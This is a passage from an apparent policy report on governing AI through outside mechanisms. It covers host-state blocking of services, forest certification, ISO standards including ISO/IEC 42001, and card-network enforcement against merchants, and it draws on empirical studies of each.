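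European governments have since sought firmer arrangements. At a meeting of EU digital ministers on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should speak with one voice and promote an international agreement on AI, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary had earlier proposed requiring frontier developers to have independent evaluators in their laboratories. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the view that AI safety is a matter for some regions but not for Europe. No such international agreement yet existed, and the most advanced laboratories are mostly outside the ministers' jurisdiction.

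### What host states can do

A host state can block a service. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used personal data, and a day later the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority rejected this argument and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Apple and Google do business in Italy, so the authority could also have put pressure on their app stores. It had far less leverage over the model, because DeepSeek had published the weights and Italians could still download them or use a copy hosted by another company.

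A state can also demand changes as a condition of staying in its market. In March 2023 the same authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the lack of a legal basis for training on personal information and of any check on users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after publishing more information about its use of data, adding an age confirmation for Italian users, and giving people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. OpenAI could limit a change to one country, as it did with the age confirmation, but the Italian regulator's order also led to a change for people in other European countries.

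Blocking and local changes work on companies that want to serve the country, but they do not help a government that wants a model the company is withholding. Britain therefore had to bargain. In October it regained access for its institute by lobbying the White House, because the companies could not promise what their home government might forbid. Britain had something to offer because its institute is the best-funded government agency focused on regular testing of leading models. A country without a comparable institute or a large market would have less to bargain with, and blocking could even backfire because it would mostly hurt the country's own users.

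### Whose rule applies when they disagree

| Disagreement over a hosted model | Whose rule applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants to supply a model, and its home state forbids it | The home state's, wherever it forbids supply | The US order of June 2026 |
| The company wants to supply a model, and a host state forbids it | The host state's, inside its own borders | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
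| The company forbids a use that a host state allows | The company's, for its own users | OpenAI's ban on political campaigning |
| The company forbids a use that its home state wants | The company's, but the state can retaliate | The Pentagon's classification of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk |

The last example followed a disagreement over the use of AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could penalise Anthropic as a supplier, but the penalty did not by itself make the company provide the service.

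A hosted model stays available in a country only if the company offers it there, the company's home state permits the supply and the host state does not block it, so the strictest of the three rules generally applies. A company can apply its own restrictions to users in any country it chooses. A home state's restrictions can apply just as widely, because the company's staff, servers and assets are within that state's reach. A host state's restrictions stop at its border unless the company extends them to other markets, as in the Brussels effect, or the host state can threaten assets that the company holds in its territory.

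No company, home state or host state can reliably force the other two to supply a model. A host state needs the consent of both the company and the home state to get access, and Britain learned in September that it could lose one of those consents without notice.

This ordering comes mostly from disputes over American companies, whose home government is unusually powerful and willing to intervene. The United States has continued to extend its controls on remote access, most recently to advanced chips in November (BIS 2026). The ordering does not hold for open-weight models. A home state may be able to stop a developer from publishing the weights, but once people abroad have downloaded them, neither the developer nor its government can switch off the copies.

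## Forest certification and enforcement through buyers

An AI company can apply its rules in every country, but only to its own customers. Under forest certification, many competing firms follow the same rules because the companies that buy their wood ask for proof of compliance.

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a convention against tropical deforestation. The next year environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-profit association that offered a voluntary, market-based way to curb it. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) recounts this history, which fits Green's finding that private actors tend to claim authority where powerful states disagree.

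### How wood earns the label

The FSC writes a standard with ten principles, such as respect for the rights of indigenous peoples, and dozens of more detailed criteria, which many countries adapt to local conditions. In Chile the standard prohibited owners from turning any more natural forest into plantations. It also restricted certificates for plantations that had replaced natural forest after a 1994 cut-off.

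Independent certifiers inspect the forests and must be accredited to show that they follow FSC procedures. A certifier audits a forest before issuing a five-year certificate and returns every year. If it finds a breach, it sends the manager a corrective action request listing the required changes. A manager who does not make them promptly can lose the certificate.

The wood in a chair passes through a sawmill, a factory and a wholesaler, and any of them could mix in other wood, so each needs its own certificate in addition to the forest's. This system of linked certificates, called the *chain of custody*, also allows firms to mix in certain kinds of uncertified wood under a separate "controlled wood" certificate. FSC (2026) counted 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates and 1,678 forest certificates, about forty to one. Around half of the chain-of-custody certificates are in Asia and the Pacific,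 according to FSC's *Reflections on 2025 and looking to the year ahead*.

The label on the finished product lets a shop or shopper choose certified wood, and large retailers can make that choice for millions of customers. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) describes an example from Chile. In 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics ran an advertisement in the New York Times urging Americans to buy Chilean timber only if it had FSC certification. Home Depot, the American hardware chain, then helped bring the two largest Chilean forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC, together with environmental groups. In 2003 the companies promised not to clear natural forest on their own land, under the Joint Solutions Project agreement. A third company joined in 2007, bringing the signatories' share of the country's plantations to 64%.

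Buyers who insist on certified wood do not always pay more for it. A review by Wolff and Schweinle (2022), *Effectiveness and Economic Viability of Forest Certification*, found a higher price in 56% of the cases that examined prices and none in the other 44%. Smallholders in one Vietnamese province earned 18% to 25% more, but they relied on donors to pay for the audits. For many large producers, the main benefit is access to export markets. Owners give up certification when the benefit is too small. At least 100 Mexican forests had obtained FSC certificates since 1996, but only 48 still held one by 2015.

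### Authority from the supply chain

The political scientist Benjamin Cashore named this arrangement *non-state market-driven governance*. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, Cashore (2002) explains that its sponsors use the supply chain, rather than state authority, to reward companies that comply and put pressure on the rest. In a literature review, the Pacific Institute (2013) adds that each company along the chain decides for itself whether to follow the rules. Certification aims to change how firms manage land, and it differs from a code that a retailer writes and polices alone because someone other than the firm checks whether the firm has complied.

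Because every participant can leave, the certification scheme needs the continued consent of several groups. *Hard Choices, Soft Law*, a book on voluntary standards, lists these groups as landowners, forestry companies, manufacturers and the buyers further down the chain. Governments matter indirectly, because they make the laws that certified firms must already obey.

"Non-state" therefore describes where the scheme's authority comes from, and governments may still help it. Mexico's environment ministry lacked the staff and money to enforce its forest rules, so it promoted FSC certification and offered economic and regulatory incentives to forests that joined. The World Bank and private foundations also supported the early effort.

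### The rival scheme

Forest owners who disliked the FSC's standard could set up another. In 1999 the Pan European Forest Certification Council began work on behalf of small forest owners in Europe. It opened to schemes from other continents in 2004 and became the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). The FSC sets international principles, while the PEFC endorses national schemes.

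Chile's forestry trade association and several quasi-governmental agencies developed one of these national schemes, CERTFOR, without involving environmental groups. Arauco and CMPC chose it for most of their subsidiaries. CERTFOR could have let them satisfy customers with weaker rules, and early outside assessments did find its protection of natural forest weak. But the final standard clearly limited clearing, and Heilmayr and Lambin think competition from the FSC may have made it stricter. Campaigners continued to criticise CERTFOR, and both companies eventually pursued FSC certification as well. The rival label did less to weaken the rules in this case because the campaign had told American buyers to ask for FSC certification.

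### Whether certification slows deforestation

Researchers cannot measure the effect of certification just by comparing certified forests with others, because of the *selection problem*. Owners who already manage their forests well have the least to change, so they are the most likely to apply, and their forests would probably have lost fewer trees anyway. In Mexico, early promoters deliberately recruited well-run forests. Certified forests there averaged about 19,200 hectares, compared with 3,200 for uncertified ones, and were farther from cities, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of size and remoteness with the effect of certification.

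Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, tried to correct for differences between forests that get certified and those that don't, and found no statistically significant effect of certification on deforestation in Mexico. According to their 2015 working paper, they compared 64 certified forests with 2,946 uncertified ones, using annual satellite images from 2001 to 2012. They matched each certified forest with uncertified forests in the same region that had a similar estimated likelihood of getting certified. They then looked at how clearing changed within each forest over time, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as a manager's skill.

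Their estimates pointed to slightly more clearing in certified forests, by 18% to 33% of the average rate, but none was statistically significant. The average forest in the sample lost only about 0.1% of its area a year, so certification had little clearing to prevent, and a modest effect would have been hard to detect. In an earlier analysis of more than 1,000 corrective action requests that auditors made to 35 Mexican forests, most concerned minor procedural matters, which also suggests that certified forests had little to change. But in a study of requests to 129 forests in 21 countries, most required substantial changes on the ground, so the Mexican pattern may not hold elsewhere.

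In Chile, the forest owners Heilmayr and Lambin studied turned 38% of their natural forest into plantations between 1986 and 2011. The researchers compared properties in the FSC, CERTFOR or the Joint Solutions Project with similar properties outside all three, before and after 2001. They found that the three regimes together reduced the annual rate of conversion by 2% to 23%, though the pooled result was not significant under one of the stricter tests (p = 0.17).

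The results for two of the separate regimes were firmer, holding in all three versions of the analysis. FSC certification alone lowered conversion by about 0.87 percentage points a year and the Joint Solutions Project alone by about 0.51, against an average conversion rate of about 2% a year across all the properties. CERTFOR was the least effective.

All three regimes banned conversion outright, so even the FSC result means that some owners probably broke the rule, although the measured period began before many had joined. The regimes also saved little natural forest in total, about 3,800 hectares over a period in which owners converted 124,000.

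The difference between Chile and Mexico probably comes from which owners joined. Chilean owners with FSC certificates had cleared less than other plantation owners before joining, as the selection problem predicts. But properties in the three regimes as a group had been losing natural forest at 1.83% a year, more than double the 0.83% rate across central Chile. The campaign had targeted the companies that were clearing the forest. Export demand alone does not seem to explain the difference, because northern Mexican forests certified to sell to Europe showed no measurable effect either.

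Later reviews also found mixed results. Wolff and Schweinle found 98 empirical studies of forest certification, but only 11 measured deforestation. Six of these reported a benefit, usually a small one, and five found no difference. The benefits could be larger in some places, such as the Congo Basin, where one study measured 48% less deforestation in certified logging areas between 2005 and 2010. Environmental groups such as WWF took part in 55% of the deforestation studies. Wolff and Schweinle could not detect a resulting bias, but warned that journals may also be less willing to publish null results.

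*Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025), written for the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit, used stricter criteria and included only studies with strong causal designs in developing countries. It found five, one of them on coffee, which were too few to combine statistically. In Indonesia, certified logging areas lost 5 percentage points less forest between 2000 and 2008. Studies of Mexico and of community forests elsewhere in Latin America found no significant reduction. A study of three countries found that tree loss fell in Indonesia, did not change in Gabon and rose in Brazil.

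Certification can therefore slow forest loss, but the research does not show that it generally does. The Chilean result also shows that high membership is weak evidence that certification works, because the effect depends on whether members were clearing forest before they joined.

### Where the certified forest is

The FSC counted 171.4 million hectares of certified forest in its 2025 report, 7.4% more than a year earlier. The total had been about 230 million in 2021, before the FSC suspended trade in certified wood from Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. The PEFC reports 296 million hectares of certified forest. Some forests hold both certificates, so the two totals overlap. *Forest programs (million hectares) and % of forest area covered*, a chart reposted by a data aggregator, shows about 9.6% of the world's forest certified under at least one of the schemes in 2023.

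Most certified forest is outside the tropics. Europe had 50.4% of the FSC's certified area in April 2019, according to FSC (2019), and still had the largest share at the end of 2025. FSC's *African impact* reports that certified area in Africa grew 18% to 11.2 million hectares, which is about 6.5% of the world total. Subtropical Asia and Latin America have some of the highest rates of deforestation, but they had only about 4% of the two schemes' combined area in 2021, according to Wolff and Schweinle.

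The scheme began as a response to tropical deforestation, but most of its members are elsewhere. A European retailer can keep a promise to sell only certified wood by buying from Sweden, which changes nothing in Cameroon's forests. Farming also drives much of the clearing in the tropics. A rancher who burns forest for pasture earns money from cattle, so a timber buyer's refusal doesn't threaten the business. Loggers who sell to local builders may never have a customer who asks for certified wood.

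Certification is also harder where government is weak. Researchers cited by Blackman and colleagues interviewed companies and landowners in Ecuador and Bolivia and concluded that certification was unlikely to bring large environmental benefits in countries with little capacity to govern forestry. Certifiers there have to work among illegal loggers and disputed land titles, although supporters had hoped that buyers' demands could make up for weak forest law.

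### Clearing that moves to other land

When owners protect one forest, clearing may move to another, a form of *displacement*. A timber company could also divide its output, sending certified wood to customers who demand it and the rest to buyers who do not. Few researchers have tested how often this happens. Wolff and Schweinle found at most two deforestation studies that had addressed it.

Heilmayr and Lambin tested whether forest clearing had shifted to nearby land by comparing uncertified properties close to participating ones with those more than four kilometres away. They found similar rates of conversion. The Joint Solutions Project may have helped prevent this kind of displacement, because it barred its members from encouraging other owners to clear forest. But the test could detect only local displacement, so it would miss cases where a buyer abroad replaced Chilean timber with wood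 from newly cleared land in another country.

The clearest case of displacement comes from Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, where communities manage forest concessions, many of them with FSC certificates. Doswald and colleagues report that deforestation fell inside the concessions where recent migrants lived, while some clearing moved into unmanaged forest nearby. The concessions still saved more carbon than the displaced clearing released. The migrants had strong farming traditions, so the displaced clearing was probably more for farmland than for timber. The evidence covers community management as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of certification. Spillover can also be beneficial, as around Ethiopian forests with certified wild coffee.

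### What an AI version would need

| Element | Forest certification | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Shared principles, adapted by country | Each developer's own usage policy and safety framework |
| Auditor | Accredited certifier that returns every year | Government institutes and other outside testers |
| Tracking | Chain of custody from forest to shop | Records kept by developers and cloud providers, for hosted models only |
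| Demanding buyer | Retailers such as Home Depot | Large companies and governments that buy AI services |

Home Depot put pressure on its suppliers, whereas AI developers currently use usage policies to set conditions for their customers. Banks, hospitals and ministries could put pressure on developers by refusing to buy from any without an independent safety audit. These customers spend enough to influence developers and have reputations to protect, but they would also need a reason to insist on audits. Home Depot acted after campaigners had told its customers about Chile's forests, while few customers of an AI service could name a harm that their purchase supports.

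An auditor of AI developers would also need leverage. A forest owner who refuses an inspection loses the certificate and possibly the customers who require it, but Anthropic had no certificate at stake when it did not give the British institute its newest Mythos model. Outsiders can check the results of forest certification without the owner's help, as Blackman and colleagues did with satellite images, whereas the evidence of how often people misuse a hosted model is in the developer's own logs.

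A chain of custody is at least conceivable for a hosted model. The developer could certify which version of the model a customer receives and which safeguards are active, and each firm that builds the model into a product could pass that statement on. Open-weight models have no counterpart to this chain. An auditor can compare the volume of certified logs entering a sawmill with the volume of certified planks leaving it, because the logs limit how many planks the mill can make. Anyone who downloads a model can copy it without limit, so there is no quantity to compare.

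Pressure from buyers also works better against some AI risks than others. In the timber trade, the seller does the damage and wants the buyer's money, so the buyer can punish it. Business customers could likewise punish a developer that skipped safety tests if it depended on them. In cases of misuse, however, the customer does the damage. A fraudster wants a model without restrictions, and a safety label would only help him avoid models that have them.

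## ISO standards and adoption through contracts and trade law

Forest certification spread where large buyers asked for it. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) spread in the same way, but also because governments refer to them in legislation and have agreed in a trade treaty to prefer international standards to their own.

### How ISO makes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as ANSI in the United States and DIN in Germany. Some are private associations and others are government agencies. A technical committee handles each subject, and ISO calls the members that commit to taking an active part in it "P-members". ISO describes five stages before publication:

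| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote for three months on whether to start | A simple majority in favour, with at least five P-members nominating experts |
| Working draft | Experts write the text, acting independently and not as national delegates | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | P-members comment on the text | Consensus in the committee |
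| Enquiry | All ISO members vote for three months | Two-thirds of P-members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All ISO members vote yes or no for two months | The same as at the enquiry stage |

Committees can now skip the committee draft, according to training material from Standards Norway (2024).

If thirty P-members and twenty other countries vote at the enquiry stage, at least twenty of the P-members must support the draft, and no more than twelve of the fifty votes can be against it. If ten P-members vote no, three more negative votes from the other countries send the draft back. No country has a veto, but a fairly small group can block a text. ISO does not count abstentions or allow proxy votes, so a country that lacks the staff to study a draft has no effect on the result.

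### Why companies adopt a voluntary document

ISO cannot fine companies that ignore its standards, but buyers can write those standards into contracts. Potoski and Prakash note in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that Ford has required its suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. General Motors and Toyota also announced a preference for certified suppliers. A parts maker that wants to sell to Ford therefore has to meet the standard even if its own government does not require it.

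Governments extend the reach of standards by referring to them in law. The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write "harmonised standards" that spell out a law's general requirements in technical detail. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, explained that regulators presume a product complies with the law if it follows such a standard. Manufacturers can prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually easier. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems. An ISO standard gives a company the same protection only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission publishes a reference to it. The main criticism, Ho-Dac reported, is that private bodies write these rules without democratic debate even though the rules have effects much like those of law.

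Trade law also pushes governments toward international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires members to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. A rule that follows the standard is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily, though other members can rebut that presumption. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species even though an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifying label. A separate WTO agreement, which binds only the members that signed it, directs public buyers to use international standards in their technical specifications.

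ISO designed its "global relevance" policy to be consistent with the WTO's principles for international standards. However, the treaty obligation applies only when a government decides to regulate, and does not require it to do so. The obligation also covers goods, whereas a chatbot that runs on foreign servers looks more like a service, for which WTO law has weaker provisions on standards.

### Standards for products and for management systems

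An ISO standard for shipping containers fixes their dimensions, so a crane in Rotterdam can lift a container packed in Shanghai. An inspector can check compliance with a tape measure. Choosing common dimensions is a coordination problem, so such a standard needs little enforcement.

ISO later moved into standards for how organisations run themselves, starting with quality management and then environmental management, as Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) recounts. A management-system standard requires a company to set objectives, assign responsibilities, train staff, keep records and review the results. It does not set product quality or how much the company may pollute. The company pays for these procedures while much of the benefit may go to others, so it has less reason to adopt them unless a customer or regulator rewards it.

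### What an ISO 14001 certificate shows

To get an ISO 14001 certificate, a facility has to review its environmental practices, adopt a plan, assign responsibilities and prepare to correct problems. An outside auditor checks that this system exists and that staff follow it, and returns every year. A company may also audit itself and declare that it complies, though ISO encourages outside certification. Potoski and Prakash put the initial cost at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

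The standard sets no emission limits. Firms must commit to obeying environmental law and to continual improvement, but they need not show that their compliance has improved, and firms with poor records can join. Two paper mills could hold the same certificate even if one released ten times as much pollution as the other. The certificate covers only the facilities it names, so a company can certify its cleanest plant and leave out the rest.

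These loose conditions helped the standard spread. By December 1999, about 13,370 organisations in 75 countries had certificates, almost 70% of them in the European Union and Japan. Ten years later, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries had them, according to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*.

### Whether ISO 14001 reduces pollution

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities that count as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance with clean-air rules. Because a facility's record may influence whether it gets certified, they first estimated each one's likelihood of certification from factors such as past violations, inspections, emissions and size, then used that estimate to correct the comparison between certified and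 uncertified facilities.

They concluded that certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year, or 7% of the year. The averages they reported differed by much less. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, so most of the estimated effect depends on their statistical correction. They suggested that outside audits discourage deliberate violations and that the management system catches violations caused by ignorance of the rules, but they had no direct evidence for either mechanism. They did not claim that the standard would work where public regulation was weaker.

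A facility can comply with US air rules without lowering its emissions, because the rules mostly govern equipment and reporting. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, therefore looked at emissions from more than 3,000 facilities and found that, after similar corrections, certified ones reduced their pollution more than the rest. Across countries, the link was weak. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, used data on 138 countries from 1991 to 2005 and found that 1% more certification was associated with about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide. They found no significant link with water pollution in the 72 countries with data. They had expected a weaker result for water because companies, regulators and campaigners pay more attention to visible pollution.

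The studies by Potoski and Prakash had combined running an environmental management system with holding a certificate for it. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) separated the two in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, since many firms had such systems before ISO 14001 existed. Using data on 7,899 US manufacturing facilities from the mid-1990s to 2001, they looked for signs of a working system, such as internal pollution audits, and compared each facility's waste with the amount expected for its size and industry.

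Facilities with a management system improved the following year, but King and colleagues found no significant further improvement from certification. Certified facilities also tended to perform worse than others in their industry. The researchers warned that most certificates were too recent for a firm conclusion about their effect.

King and colleagues still saw certification as informative. Facilities were more likely to certify when their buyers were far away or abroad, which suggests that such buyers use certificates to learn whether a supplier has a management system, since they cannot easily check for themselves. But they would be wrong to infer that the supplier is cleaner than its competitors. King and colleagues also pointed out a paradox in the design of such standards. If a standard's practices help weak performers most, weak performers will want to join, and the certificate can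 no longer identify the best firms.

Other studies give mixed results. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an environmental management system and 50 without one over twelve years, and found no statistically significant difference in how fast the two groups improved in any of six areas. A sample that small could miss a modest effect. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) studied US makers of transport equipment and found more promising results for large firms. The research suggests that a working management system has some benefit, at least where regulators already enforce environmental law, but a certificate is weak evidence of how much a particular plant pollutes.

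### ISO/IEC 42001 and severe AI risks

In December 2023 ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. To conform, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and their effects on people and society, monitor the results and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it explains why. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an anonymous online guide, notes that the standard shares clauses with ISO's quality and information-security standards, so a company already certified to those can add this one more easily.

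Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January that it had received a certificate and called itself one of the first frontier AI laboratories to do so. Schellman Compliance, a certification firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. Anthropic presented the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for managing AI risks, which is close to what King and colleagues found an ISO 14001 certificate could show.

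A certificate's scope matters as much as its holder. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* lists a certificate for the software company's AI Platform, its Agentforce agents and the AI features in its Slack messaging service. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. That certificate concerns Amazon's management of Bedrock, so customers cannot rely on it as evidence of how developers trained or tested their models. Any organisation in any country can apply for certification, including Chinese developers and companies that have made no other safety commitments.

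ISO/IEC 42001 does not specifically address severe risks from frontier models. It sets no capability level at which a developer must add safeguards or delay a release, and it prescribes no tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can include these risks in its own assessment, and the auditor would then check that the developer followed its own procedure. Capability thresholds come from safety frameworks, such as the one under which OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical".

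Anthropic obtained its certificate seventeen months before Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A management-system audit checks whether a company has a process for testing its models but does not repeat the tests, so the auditors did not necessarily make a mistake.

ISO could write a standard with specific tests and thresholds, but it would struggle to keep up with the technology. Its three fixed-length ballots take eight months, not counting drafting, and Anthropic forecasts that rivals could match its Mythos model in less time.

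### Who wins in private standard-setting

A new standard costs some companies more than others. If ISO adopts one manufacturer's design, only its competitors have to retool. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that companies benefit most when their national standards system fits well with the international one, because they learn of proposals early and can present a common position.

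In Germany, one national body collects the views of industry and takes them to ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, loosely coordinated by ANSI, so American companies have often learned of a proposal too late to change it. Büthe and Mattli's surveys of companies in the United States and Europe supported this account for product standards. In accounting, where the United States has one dominant standard-setter, they found that American interests did better.

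One reply is that ISO's procedure restrains any country or industry that tries to impose its preferences. Germany and Kenya each have one vote, and a quarter of the votes can stop a draft. ISO's rules aim for worldwide consensus, and it pairs members from richer and poorer countries in "twinning" partnerships to help the poorer countries take part.

These protections do more to prevent a bad final text than to prevent unequal influence over the draft. The experts in the working group decide what the text contains, which gives an advantage to companies that can pay for staff to attend for years. A national body can also represent its industry faithfully and neglect everyone else. The Pacific Institute concluded in 2000 that private firms had heavily influenced ISO's work and that its standards had mainly served their interests. Hadfield and Clark see a "democratic deficit" in leaving AI standards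 to industry, since many of the choices are about values.

ISO/IEC 42001 left countries relatively little to disagree about, because it lets each company choose which risks to manage and how. The committee that wrote it first met in Beijing in 2018, with the American standards body as its secretariat. A standard that named the capabilities too dangerous to release would burden some developers far more than others, and their countries' standards bodies could block it with only a little over a quarter of the votes.

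## Card networks and enforcement through access to payment

Forest owners and manufacturers can sell without a certificate to customers who don't ask for one. An online shop would find it much harder to operate without card payments, and in much of the world most cards run on the networks of Visa or Mastercard. Visa (2026) reports reaching more than 200 countries and territories. Card payment is therefore a *chokepoint*, a service that many businesses need and few firms supply, and the networks can use it to enforce rules on unwilling businesses.

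### The parties to a card payment

Suppose a woman in Lyon buys shoes from an online shop in Canada. She is the *cardholder*, and the bank that gave her the card is the *issuing bank*. The shop is the *merchant*. It has an account with a different bank, the *acquiring bank* or acquirer, which collects its card payments. The *network* connects the two banks. A *processor* often does the technical work for either bank.

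*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes what happens when a customer clicks "buy". The shop sends her card number and the price to its bank, known as the acquirer, which asks the customer's bank for approval over the card network. The customer's bank can consider her balance, the acquirer's country and a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business. If it approves, it reserves the money, and a second message transfers it, typically about a day later.

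A cardholder can dispute a charge months after paying. If the shop has disappeared by then, its acquirer (the bank that handles its card payments) bears the loss, so acquirers charge risky merchants more. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales in fees, while an online pharmacy or pornography site might pay 10% or more. The acquirer may also hold back a tenth of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months.

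### How a network rule reaches the merchant

The shop in Canada has no contract with the network. Visa publishes its rules as terms for the financial institutions in its system, and refers merchants to their agreements with their acquirers. The acquirer has to pass the rules on to merchants. In its June 2026 rulebook, Mastercard (2026) requires acquirers to include the substance of many of its rules in every merchant's contract and exclude any conflicting terms. Smaller sellers often sign up through an intermediary called a payment facilitator, but the acquirer is responsible for those sellers' conduct too.

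Before signing a merchant, the acquirer must check that it is a genuine business and complies with the law. The acquirer must then keep monitoring the merchant and, if one branch breaks a rule, make sure that all the others comply. The deadlines have become tighter. Since 24 July 2026, according to Equifax's *Beyond Compliance*, acquirers have had three days to open an investigation once a merchant meets Mastercard's criteria for a possible scam, and must cut off a confirmed scammer immediately.

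Mastercard's main rule on content, number 5.12.7, covers illegal and "brand-damaging" sales. A sale must comply with the laws that apply to the merchant, the cardholder, both banks and Mastercard itself. A pharmacy can therefore break the rule by sending pills to a country that prohibits them, even if its own country allows the sale. The rule also bans material that is patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value, such as images of child exploitation or non-consensual sex. It covers images made with AI and unauthorised synthetic likenesses of real people, such as those that "nudify" services produce. Mastercard can also prohibit a legal sale if it decides, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", that the sale may harm its reputation.

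Visa similarly bans payments for depictions of child sexual abuse, rape and bestiality, including computer-generated ones. Its core rules include a section on "Integrity Risk" (Visa, 2024). Neither network bans pornography as such.

Enforcement often starts with a complaint. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, the card network warns the merchant's bank, called the acquirer, which investigates and may contest the complaint. If the bank accepts the complaint, it must prevent further sales of that kind or pay escalating fines. Mastercard can now charge an acquirer $200,000 for each merchant that breaks rule 5.12.7. If the acquirer can prove that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, the charge may instead be $2,500 a day. An acquirer that ignores a notice may also have to pay for an outside audit of its business.

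The merchant's bank, called the acquirer, can ask Mastercard to review a penalty, but the merchant usually has to rely on that bank to defend it. A shop that takes $100,000 a year by card and pays 2% in fees brings its bank at most $2,000, so the bank has little reason to risk a $200,000 penalty on the shop's behalf.

A merchant that loses its card-processing account can find it harder to get another. Acquirers record merchants they have dropped in a Mastercard database called MATCH, and check it before accepting new merchants. An entry normally stays for five years. Other banks may still accept the merchant, but many will refuse, and others will charge more. Mistakes can be awkward to correct because the bank that made the entry maintains it. Mastercard (2025) tells Californians who want to exercise their privacy rights over a MATCH record to contact that bank.

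These incentives can lead banks to go further than the network asked. In May 2026 Mastercard reminded acquirers of the legal requirements for vaping products in the United States and elsewhere. In a letter that July, Mastercard (2026) had to clarify that it had not asked any acquirers to change how they dealt with sellers of lawful products.

### A security standard for almost every shop

The networks' most widely applied rule protects card data. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and two years later they founded a council to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, limiting which staff can see them and testing security regularly. Any business that stores, processes or transmits card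 data has to comply, whatever its size.

The PCI Security Standards Council writes the card industry's data security standard, but the card networks enforce it through acquirers, the banks that handle merchants' card payments. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire about their own practices. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) sets out separate requirements for dealing with a data breach.

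As with ISO 14001, the business pays for security while much of the benefit goes to others, in this case banks and cardholders. But the networks made it a condition of accepting cards, and their member banks had a financial interest in enforcing that condition.

Many organisations covered by PCI DSS do not fully comply with it. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also assesses businesses against the standard, reported that only 27.9% of organisations maintained full compliance in 2019.

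### The banks behind spam

Computer scientists have tested how well cutting off payment works against sellers who deliberately break the law. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced the business behind spam email from the message to the payment. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and focused on sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. These sites belonged to 45 sales programmes, many of which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission.

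The researchers tried to buy 120 products with Visa cards, and 76 of the payments were authorised. Only 13 acquiring banks handled those 76 payments. Three banks provided payment services for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, measured by spam volume, not sales. This estimate assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, and the researchers found only two exceptions.

Other parts of the spam business also depended on a few suppliers. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the domains in the study. But spammers could buy a new domain for less than a dollar and replace a server almost as easily, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one of the banks had not already appeared in the study.

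McCoy and colleagues then studied what happened when sellers lost their accounts. Brand owners had begun to make test purchases, identify the seller's bank and complain to the card networks. Over two years, the researchers placed 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes, and 429 of the orders succeeded. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account went out of use within 30 days of a complaint.

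The researchers checked what happened to their next order from the same seller after an account went out of use:

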